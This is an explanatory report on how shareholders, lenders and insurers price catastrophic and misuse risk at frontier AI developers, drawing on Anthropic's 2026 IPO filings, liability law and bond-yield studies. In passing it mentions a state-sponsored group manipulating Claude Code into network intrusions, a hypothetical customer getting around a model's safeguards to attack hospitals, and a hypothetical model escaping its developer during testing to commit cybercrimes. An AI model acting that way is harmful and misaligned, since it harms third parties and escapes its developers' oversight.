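# How lenders, insurers and investors price catastrophic and misuse risk at frontier AI developers

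## How can harm done with an AI model become a loss for those who financed its developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI). Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models and sell computing power to other developers. Training and running these models costs so much that developers depend on shareholders, on banks and credit funds, and on the companies that sell them chips and data-centre capacity. Insurers cover some of their liabilities. Developers warn investors that people could use the models to make weapons or break into computer networks, and that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Anyone who finances such a company takes on part of that risk, and the size of that part depends on how much of the harm becomes a financial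 cost to the company.

Anthropic offers the most detailed picture because it had to disclose its finances to list its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It earns most of its revenue from its Claude models. The company raised more than $107 billion from its initial public offering (IPO) and a simultaneous private placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its contractual obligations are much larger, at $895.4 billion according to its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Substantially all of that is for computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

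### What each financier can gain and lose

A shareholder owns part of whatever the company has left after paying everyone else. The possible gain is unlimited, but a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, because courts won't make shareholders pay for harm the company did. Someone who bought Anthropic at the offering price of $83 was up 17% by the end of the first day, and could still lose the whole investment. Shareholders in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta also own search, advertising, retail or cloud computing businesses, so the same accident would reduce the value of each share by a smaller proportion.

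A lender can earn no more than the agreed interest but can lose its principal. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a $35 billion private-credit deal (lending by investment funds outside the public bond market) to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Investors in $24 billion of senior debt, which the borrower repays first, accepted a yield of 5.75%, as The Paypers reported in *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. Buyers of $4.5 billion of junior debt, which bears losses earlier, got 8.5%. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle that owns the chips would sell them, and the chip designer Broadcom would make up any shortfall for the senior investors, according to the journalist 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The junior investors have no such guarantee. A $63 billion financing in October was structured similarly.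 Three banks arranged the senior loans and Blackstone committed to the debt below them, as Khaleej Times reported in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

An AI developer's suppliers are often also its investors. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by June (Roytburg, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). It also expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic for computing between 2026 and 2036, and SpaceX expects up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the companies that bought shares in the private placement (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If Anthropic failed, a supplier that had invested in it would lose both its stake and a very large customer.

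An insurer collects a premium and pays claims up to the policy limit. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks while facing lawsuits that could run into the billions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

A hypothetical developer has assets of $100 billion, owes $20 billion to lenders who hold no collateral, and carries $300 million of liability insurance. If a court orders it to pay victims $10 billion, the insurer pays $300 million, shareholders lose the other $9.7 billion, and the lenders lose nothing. If the court instead orders $90 billion, the insurer still pays $300 million, and the remaining claims come to $109.7 billion against assets of $100 billion. If lenders and victims rank equally, each gets about 91 cents on the dollar. Shareholders lose everything, lenders lose about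 $1.8 billion, and victims go short by nearly $8 billion. In the most extreme case, where AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically, as the commentator thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Exposure, expected loss and the risk premium

Financiers can see a developer's direct exposures much more easily than its indirect ones. A direct exposure is a loss that the company bears under a contract, records in its accounts or faces in a claim already made. Anthropic's direct exposures include its computing bills and its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, part of which Semafor expected it to pay from its own funds. An indirect exposure is harm to others that costs the company money only if a court, regulator, customer or market passes the cost back. If a fraudster cheats a stranger using emails written with a chatbot, the stranger's loss is an indirect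 exposure for the chatbot's maker.

Much indirect exposure comes from downstream misuse, which is harm that a user or third party does with a developer's model, against the developer's rules. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, from NDTV Profit, reports a case that Anthropic described in its S-1. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, in an attempt to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Misuse also carries tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, for example if a model helps someone release a biological weapon.

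To put a price on either, a financier starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a developer's backers face a 1% chance in a given year of losing $50 billion to an AI-assisted catastrophe, their expected loss is $500 million a year. Most investors would want more than that for bearing it, because a rare ruinous loss is worse for them than a steady bill with the same average. The extra is the risk premium. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express the idea as a risk-adjusted value:

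RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the probability-weighted average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes spread, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. In the example, the standard deviation is about $5 billion. With λ at 0.1, the investor deducts roughly another $500 million, which doubles the charge. A $500 million bill that was sure to come due would carry no such premium, because its outcomes would have no spread.

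The formula is rough because standard deviation treats surprising gains and losses alike. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also concede that the formula may miss fines and legal liabilities, and they argue that λ falls during periods of hype. A larger limitation is that E(X) covers only the investor's own returns. Unless the analyst deliberately adds harm to others, that harm counts only if it leads to a loss for the company.

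### One attack on a hospital network

Suppose that a paying customer gets around the safeguards on a developer's model, uses it to find weaknesses in a hospital network's software, and locks the network's records. Hospitals divert ambulances and cancel operations for two weeks. The attack harms patients and causes $2 billion in financial damage. The developer's backers lose money only if someone makes the company bear the cost, because the attack does not itself change the company's accounts.

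The hospitals and patients can sue for damages. The attacker may be abroad or unable to pay, which gives them a reason to sue the developer, though liability law determines whether it owes them anything. Anthropic told investors that it could face suits over harm its models cause, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Even a suit that fails costs legal fees. If a suit succeeds, the insurer pays up to its limit and the company pays the rest from cash that in effect belongs to its shareholders.

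Much of the harm may never become a loss for the developer's backers. Suppose the chance of such an attack in a given year is 10%, and the expected harm to hospitals and patients is therefore $200 million. Investigators have a 50% chance of tracing the attack to the model. If they do, there is a 20% chance that a court holds the developer responsible, in which case it assigns the developer half the damage, or $1 billion. Expected damages are 10% × 50% × 20% × $1 billion, or $10 million. On these invented numbers, the developer's backers have reason to charge for a twentieth of the expected harm.

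A regulator can also fine the developer if a law gives it that power and the developer has broken a duty. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies across the industry when Anthropic's prospectus appeared, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

A developer can lose customers over harm done with its model without any court ruling. Other hospitals may refuse to buy from the company whose model shut down a neighbouring hospital, and banks may follow them. *IPO de Anthropic* (IT Masters Mag, 2026) reports that Anthropic named lost customers and lower revenue among the possible results of harmful use. SpaceX similarly warned in its own prospectus that exploitative images from its Grok model might provoke a backlash from users or advertisers, Gizmodo noted. A fall in sales would hurt Anthropic more than most companies,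 because its revenue rises and falls with use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Had customers bought 10% less while costs stayed the same, the operating loss would have been nearly $2.3 billion. The additional loss of about $1.7 billion in one quarter is close to the entire damage in the hospital case. If sales stayed low, lenders would have cause to worry too, because Anthropic warned that slower growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

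A government can also interrupt a model's sale or training. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order arose from concern about a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fear of misuse alone was enough to interrupt sales. After an actual attack, officials might also halt a model still in training. Anthropic told investors that a training run can last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. A halt would therefore waste computing power that the developer had already paid for, while its rivals went on training.

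Developers uninvolved in the attack may also lose money. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If legislators responded to the hospital attack by requiring tests of every advanced model, OpenAI's investors would bear part of the cost, even if the attacker had used a competitor's model and OpenAI had been careful.

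The attack can also change the terms on which the developer gets money and insurance. At the next renewal, its insurer may raise the premium or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. US insurers have been seeking exclusions for business customers generally, and state commissioners had approved more than 80% of their requests by April 2026, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Lenders alarmed by the attack could likewise ask for more interest on new loans or refuse to lend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he hopes for an investment-grade credit rating and would like to use debt in future.

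### Where the cost can stop

On most of these routes, someone other than the developer's financiers can end up bearing the cost. Patients bear any harm that nobody compensates. The hospital network bears the cost of cancelled operations, and its own cyber insurer pays for part of the damage. The Casualty Actuarial Society has suggested that actuaries may need to revisit their assumptions about how often attacks occur, since systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could make effective attacks easier. If attacks do become easier, hospitals will pay for the risk through higher premiums, and the developer's shareholders and lenders will pay nothing. LawAI, a research institute, makes a comparison with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but ignores that benefit, whereas an insurer that covers most of the street has reason to care about it. An insurer that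 covered the developer and most of the hospitals would likewise have reason to care about the hospitals' losses as well as the developer's.

Companies can also use contracts to shift AI losses, through indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and limits on liability, as Bloomberg Law explained in *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Such a limit can bind the developer's customers, but not a patient who never signed anything. An exclusion in the developer's own insurance leaves shareholders with losses that the insurer would otherwise have paid. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses", as quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

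The loss that reaches financiers may be too small to notice. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Paying the full $2 billion would use 1.5% of that, and its lenders would still be repaid. The loss would be a little over 0.1% of the company's value at the offering price, about $1.5 trillion. An attack on this scale matters to financiers mainly because lost sales or a shutdown might follow. A catastrophe hundreds of times larger could cause lenders losses, though the company could not pay for all the harm at that size.

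The evidence therefore has to show whether shareholders, lenders and insurers demand anything for the chance that harm to outsiders will cause the developer losses, beyond what they demand for computing bills, dependence on a few customers and lawsuits already on file. They could demand a higher yield, a lower valuation or a contract term such as a guarantee or an exclusion, or they could refuse to fund or insure the developer at all.

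Yields, valuations, contract terms and refusals to invest all have ordinary causes as well. The junior lenders in the June chip deal earn 2.75 percentage points more than the senior ones, but that gap compensates them for their lower rank, the missing guarantee and every reason Anthropic might default. The data firm PitchBook (2026) saw a risk premium in Anthropic's IPO pricing and tied it to the company's need for a credible plan to use several computing suppliers after 2029. Some investors turned down the June deal, objecting that the borrower, a vehicle Apollo's side had set up to own the chips, would draw the money in stages, which can reduce the yield. Any of these counts as pricing misuse or catastrophe only if it changes with that risk while the direct exposures stay the same.

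## How much of a catastrophe should a price reflect?

Financiers who charge little for catastrophic risk may have overlooked it, or they may have correctly concluded that most of the damage would fall on others. To tell which, we need to know what a fully informed, purely profit-seeking financier would charge. That price differs for shareholders, lenders and insurers, but for all of them it reflects much less than the full damage to society.

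### One catastrophe and four expected losses

A hypothetical developer's shares are worth $1 trillion in total. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that one of its models causes a catastrophe costing $3 trillion. Society's expected loss is 0.5% of $3 trillion, or $15 billion a year.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their $1 trillion stake, and their expected loss is $5 billion a year. It falls further if courts hold the developer responsible for only part of the damage, as they might if an attacker and a careless customer also contributed. If courts attribute a tenth of the damage to the developer, it owes $300 billion, and the shareholders' expected loss is $1.5 billion a year.

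A lender would charge for the risk through the credit spread, the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate. If the catastrophe destroys the company and the lender recovers nothing, the lender loses on average 0.5% of its loan each year and needs about 0.5 percentage points of extra interest to break even. But it would probably recover something. If the developer owed lenders $100 billion and victims $3 trillion, and its assets kept their value of $1.1 trillion, lenders and victims ranking equally would each get about 35 cents on the dollar. An extra 0.32 points of interest would then cover the lenders' expected loss. If the court awarded victims only $300 billion, shareholders would bear the whole loss and lenders would have no reason to charge for the risk.

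Lenders may also expect a government bailout. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the possibility of a bailout limits what people think they can lose, an effect economists call charity hazard. If lenders saw a 50% chance of a rescue and would recover nothing without one, they would need only 0.25 points.

An insurer with a policy limit of $1 billion would expect to pay 0.5% of that each year, or $5 million. It would pay the same $1 billion whether a court awarded $300 billion or $3 trillion, so its premium would not reflect how bad the catastrophe might be.

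| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss if the developer is liable for all the damage | Expected yearly loss if it is liable for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Shareholders | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Lenders, per $1 billion lent, with no recovery in bankruptcy | $5 million | Nothing |
| Insurer with a $1 billion limit | $5 million | $5 million |

### What a constant risk does to a share price

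A share entitles its owner to profits for as long as the company lasts, so a small yearly risk of catastrophe affects the price more than it might seem. This yearly risk, h, is a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet. Without any catastrophe, a steadily growing company is worth CF/(r − g), where CF is next year's cash flow to shareholders, g is the rate at which that cash flow grows, and r is the yearly return that investors require. For example, a company with a cash flow of $40 billion next year and r − g of 4% is worth $1 trillion.

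Now suppose that a catastrophe would end the cash flow for good. The chance that the company is still paying shrinks by a fraction h every year, which has almost the same effect on expected cash flow as growth that is slower by h. The value becomes:

V = CF / (r − g + h)

With h at 0.5%, the company is worth $40 billion divided by 4.5%, or $889 billion, which is 11% less than before. If the courts attribute only a tenth of the damage to the developer, each catastrophe costs shareholders 30% of the company instead of all of it. The effective hazard is then 0.15%, and the price falls by less than 4%.

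Nobody could find an 11% discount by looking at the price alone, because an analyst who ignored catastrophe but expected growth to be half a point slower would arrive at the same $889 billion. Analysts who agree about catastrophe can also disagree about r − g, which gives a value before any discount of $1.33 trillion at 3% and $800 billion at 5%. Investors in actual developers have disagreed at least as much about the value of future growth. In mid-2025 they valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times, according to figures Trout collected.

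A change in the hazard is easier to look for than its level. Researchers use an event study, which tests whether a price moved abnormally when news arrived. News that doubled the hazard from 0.5% to 1% would cut the example company's value by 10%, which ought to stand out. News that raised it from 0.5% to 0.6% would cut the value by about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. A model that can help attackers can probably also do more paid work. If the same announcement raises both the hazard and expected growth by 0.1 points, the two effects cancel out and the share price does not move, even though investors have fully priced in the danger.

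### When a company cannot pay for the damage

A company is judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay the damages a court could order, which leaves it with too little reason to prevent the harm. Trout sets out the theory, drawing in part on the economist Steven Shavell's work. In the example, suppose a safety programme costs $4 billion a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. Society should want the programme because it would save $7.5 billion a year, but shareholders would save only $2.5 billion. Even with investors judging the risk correctly, the share price would fall if managers announced the programme and rise if they cancelled it.

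The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that a company with few assets might even take too much care. Money it spends on safety is money its victims could otherwise claim if it went bankrupt, so the victims in effect pay part of the safety bill. Shavell replied that this matters less the lower the probability of harm. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, victims would have claimed the money in only one year out of 200, so shareholders still bear 99.5 cents of every dollar spent on safety. According to Trout, studies of environmental liability, including one of drilling companies, found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms do take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

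Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. Trout considered whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, which insurers could feasibly cover in full or nearly so. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but several start-ups plausibly could not. Trout thought that Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money if the liability did not scare their investors away.

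Anthropic's financial position has changed a great deal since then. A $20 billion judgment would have taken only about 15% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June 2026. But in a bankruptcy, its cloud suppliers could also file claims, which would reduce the victims' share. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud whether or not it uses the capacity, and its commitment to Amazon is equally firm, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Victims would also have trouble reaching the chips that Anthropic leases from the vehicle set up by Apollo's side, because the vehicle owns them. A $3 trillion judgment would be far more than Anthropic could pay. It would also strain companies with market values in the trillions, because much of that value consists of expected future profits, which a court cannot seize and sell.

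Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main reason developers might take too little care. The standard theory assumes that a company cares only about its current assets. It leaves out future profits, which bankruptcy would destroy, and motives other than money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. Industry leaders describe the race to build advanced AI as deciding the fate of humanity, and a company that believes this may accept risks that a purely financial owner would pay to avoid.

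The point about future profits matters less in this example because the $1 trillion market value already includes them. The point about motives is more serious, but it concerns how a developer responds to a price. Investors could charge the right amount for catastrophe and still have little influence on a founder who expects to win the race.

A self-interested investor should also charge more for harm to a developer's customers than for equal harm to everyone else, because customers can make the developer lose money without suing. If the developer's coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down customers' systems, other customers can pay less or buy elsewhere. Trout contrasts this with a model that escapes from its developer's computers during testing and commits cybercrimes against strangers. The strangers have no purchases to withhold, so the developer would pay for the harm mainly through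 courts and regulators, although nervous customers may leave as well. Most of the catastrophes that developers warn about, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would hurt mainly strangers.

### Investors who own the whole market

The calculation so far includes only shareholders' stakes in the developer. Pension funds and index funds often own a small part of almost every listed company, so a catastrophe would also cause losses on their other holdings, and limited liability does not protect them from those losses.

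Suppose that a third of the $3 trillion of damage falls on other listed companies, and that the developer divides everything it has among the victims in proportion to their losses. Investors who own the whole market lose the $1 trillion developer and suffer $1 trillion of damage at their other companies. Those companies receive about $330 billion in compensation, so the investors' total loss is about $1.67 trillion, compared with $1 trillion for people who own only the developer. Halving the risk would save the whole-market investors about $4.2 billion a year, just enough to justify the $4 billion safety programme that the developer's other shareholders would reject. They would also mind less if the developer slowed down and lost customers to a rival, because they own the rival too.

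This gives such funds a good reason to want safer developers, but it doesn't necessarily lower the developer's share price. Selling the shares would not protect a fund's holdings in hospitals and banks from an attack. The buyer would receive the same dividends as before, and one who owned nothing else would pay the same price for the shares. The fund would do better to keep its shares and vote for more safety. At Anthropic, however, it would lose any ordinary vote that the founders opposed, because they jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, as thezvi explains. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic have no ordinary voting rights. In the example, two-thirds of the damage also falls on households, governments and unlisted businesses, which whole-market funds don't own.

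Owning the whole market can still affect the price through the risk premium. The developer's shares would become worthless just as investors' other holdings were falling, and an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists often describe this with relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). If γ is 2 and the catastrophe cuts investors' consumption by 10%, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.9², or about 1.23, times as much. Investors would then treat their expected loss of $5 billion as if it were about $6.2 billion. The additional $1.2 billion is much smaller than the $10 billion gap between the shareholders' expected loss and society's.

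### Why extinction need not affect share prices or credit spreads

After human extinction there would be no courts and no claims to pay, and government bonds and supermarket shares would be as worthless as Anthropic's own shares and bonds. An investor therefore gains nothing by avoiding the company that might cause the extinction. Even an investor who thought extinction likely would have no selfish reason to demand a wider credit spread from Anthropic than from a supermarket chain because of that risk.

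The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express this formally. The price of an asset is the average of its possible payments, each weighted by how much investors would value an extra dollar in that future. After extinction the weight is zero for every asset. It is also zero in a future of unlimited abundance, where an extra dollar would buy nothing that people could not already have. In their earlier version, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, used the shorthand "doom" and "bliss" for these outcomes. Take two assets, A and B, that pay out on the same date. If p is the chance that neither doom nor bliss arrives before then, and M is the weight investors put on a dollar, the ratio of their prices is:

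V(A) / V(B) = (p × E[M·A | neither]) / (p × E[M·B | neither])

The expectations cover only the futures in which neither has happened. Since p appears in both the numerator and the denominator, it cancels out. A higher chance of extinction therefore lowers the price of both assets by the same proportion and leaves their relative price unchanged.

A risk that would destroy one company lowers the value of its shares relative to a government bond, whereas a risk of extinction lowers the value of all long-lived assets, including long-term government bonds. An analyst who takes a discount rate from the bond market has therefore already included whatever extinction risk bond investors believe in, and would count it twice by adding the hazard rate h for extinction.

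### What interest rates could reveal

Extinction risk could still affect the price of money in the future compared with money today, which is the interest rate. A simplified formula is:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, on a loan with no risk of default. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the extra return people want because they would rather consume now than later. The hazard h is the yearly chance of extinction, which gives people less reason to save. The growth rate g now refers to people's consumption, not a company's cash flow, and γ (gamma) is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

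*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses a version of this formula in which extinction risk is part of ρ. If impatience and growth are both 1%, γ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 1%, a yearly extinction risk of 0.5% would raise the rate to 2.5%, and a risk of 10% would raise it to 12%. Investors cannot tell from the rate alone whether growth or extinction risk has changed, because growth of 1.5% with no extinction risk would also give 2.5%.

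Chow and colleagues then checked whether interest rates respond to expected growth. They used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because the yields on these bonds show the real interest rate without requiring a forecast of inflation. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared ten-year rates with professional forecasts of long-run growth from a survey covering 89 countries and, after adjusting for the risk that some governments might default, found that higher expected growth went with higher rates.

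The paper acknowledges that its four-country comparison is only suggestive, partly because the data points overlap. To get closer to cause and effect, it also examines how rates responded when new patents changed growth expectations. These tests all concern growth, so for the effect of extinction risk the paper relies on theory and on earlier research into mortality and saving.

In the online post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either investors thought AI was unlikely to transform the economy in that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. Low rates therefore don't show whether investors have considered extinction and dismissed it or have never thought about it. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic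 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet visible in interest rates.

The formula also leaves out uncertainty. People who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. Chow and colleagues account for this by subtracting half of γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the interest rate falls by 2 percentage points. A transformation that might make people either much richer or much poorer could therefore lower rates even if average growth rose.

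### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. They measured how yields on US government bonds moved in the weeks before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Much of the fall came before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

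Many other things move bond yields, so the authors repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates in place of the release dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, very few of the random sets produced falls as large in the yields of 10- to 20-year bonds. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The result was weaker over 30 days on either side, where the figure was 13%, which most economists would not accept as evidence. Another test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yield data in time, gave 8% for the shorter window.

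The paper next sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13, where the date moved further away. Dropping any single release made little difference to the overall pattern.

The fall in interest rates is puzzling under the simple formula, because faster AI progress should raise expected growth, extinction risk or both, and so raise rates. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with γ at 2, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year to explain the fall. A drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss, which is the same change multiplied by γ, would also explain it. The 2025 version, which covered only releases from 2023 and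 2024, put the second figure at 0.132 points. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell in either version whether investors became less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about abundance, since both have the same effect on bond prices.

They could test whether a change in the chance of doom or bliss was the whole explanation. If only that chance has changed, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same date should keep the same relative price. Around the model releases, the relative price shifted for bonds of nine years or longer. Under their theory, investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly long-run inflation.

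A survivable catastrophe would affect yields in the opposite way from extinction. If the government still pays its debts while everyone is poorer, its bonds pay out when money is most valuable. Andrews and Farboodi note that this kind of disaster risk can raise the price of safe bonds and lower their yields. With γ at 2, a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts consumption by 30% would lower the interest rate by about 0.5 points, because an extra dollar would be worth about twice as much after the disaster as before it. The same chance of extinction would raise the rate by 0.5 points. Falling yields could therefore mean that investors fear extinction less or fear a survivable disaster more.

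Other explanations for low interest rates don't involve a catastrophe. A model by the economist Caleb Maresca divides households into those who own shares and those who live on their wages. As AI threatens their pay, wage earners save more, which pushes down the return on safe assets. The safe rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). An earlier Maresca model, in which people race to invest, produced rates as high as 16%. The newsletter publisher Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

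The bond manager PIMCO also suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that workers worried about their jobs may save more. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty played little role in their model, but the model treats the whole population as one average person, who cannot lose a job to someone else's AI system. They also mention work suggesting that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, or direct more income to wealthy households that save much of it.

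The pattern may depend on which models one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the sample to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found that the effect did not differ meaningfully with the direction in which Metaculus forecasts had moved, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found that direction important in their sample. Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may have been responding to who would profit from it. Alternatively, the release dates may have coincided with unrelated news.

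The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Björkegren added up the estimates from the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's work and found that model releases in 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, at a time when those yields averaged about 4.25%. For doom or bliss alone to explain this, investors' estimate of their yearly chance would have had to fall by 3 percentage points. Investors would therefore have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or about 60% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors ever thought the chance was that high.

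Share prices and credit spreads around the same releases also show little sign of fear. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several developers use. Credit spreads on highly rated corporate bonds widened around releases that forecasters took to signal slower progress, and did not change significantly around those that suggested faster progress. These spreads cover companies of all kinds, so they cannot show what lenders charge AI developers. But if lenders in general had been worried mainly about dangerous advances, spreads would probably have widened when progress was faster.

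## Does a developer pay when someone misuses its model?

In the hospital example, the developer's backers could expect to lose only $10 million a year in damages, although the expected harm to hospitals and patients was $200 million. Much of the gap came from assuming a 20% chance that a court would hold the developer responsible once investigators had traced the attack to its model. That figure was invented, and nobody can yet measure the real one because US courts have not settled when the maker of an AI model must pay for what other people do with it. Unless Congress passes a comprehensive law, the answer may vary from state to state, as the lawyer Dov Grunschlag explained in Psychiatric Times' *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (2025).

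### What the hospital would have to prove

The hospital's most obvious claim would be negligence. To win, it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused harm a court can compensate.

A duty of care is hard to establish because the hospital network never dealt with the developer. US courts generally expect a company to take reasonable care when its own activity puts strangers in physical danger. They are more reluctant to make it control other people's behaviour or pay strangers for purely financial losses. Patients harmed by the delays would therefore have a stronger claim than the hospital network, and the developer might never have to pay for much of the $2 billion in financial damage.

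To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court would look at what other developers do, but it could still find the whole industry careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

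B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of that loss. For the safety programme in the previous section, B was $4 billion a year and P × L was $7.5 billion. A developer that rejected the programme would be negligent even though its shareholders would have come out ahead, because negligence law counts losses to strangers that the shareholders' calculation leaves out. Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law can also give legal weight to voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, because a court can use them to judge what was reasonable. But a claimant would have to get most of the evidence for P and B from the developer's records, and developers publish little about how they test their safeguards.

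Causation has two parts. The hospital must first show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the developer had been careful. The developer could reply that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. The hospital must then show that the attacker's crime did not break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Courts used to find more readily that a third party's deliberate crime broke this chain. Under the modern approach, the crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can be liable for the next one.

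A developer that tests its models for hacking ability, trains them to refuse hacking requests and warns investors about hackers would struggle to call a hack unforeseeable. Its warnings help protect it against shareholder complaints that it hid the risk, but the hospital could use them as evidence. Kierans and colleagues would go further and give AI companies a responsibility similar to that of nuclear operators, which are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. US courts don't have to adopt this proposal.

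Damage is the easiest part for the hospital to prove, because it has repair bills and records of cancelled operations. But many states divide damages according to fault, so the hospital may have to collect part of the money from an attacker it cannot find.

### A product, a service or speech

Product liability would let a claimant win without proving that the developer was careless. The claimant would instead have to show that the product was defective, for example because its design was unsafe or its warnings were inadequate. Manufacturers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, so the hospital could argue that weak safeguards are a design defect. This advantage is limited, because courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was practical, which requires much of the same evidence as proving negligence.

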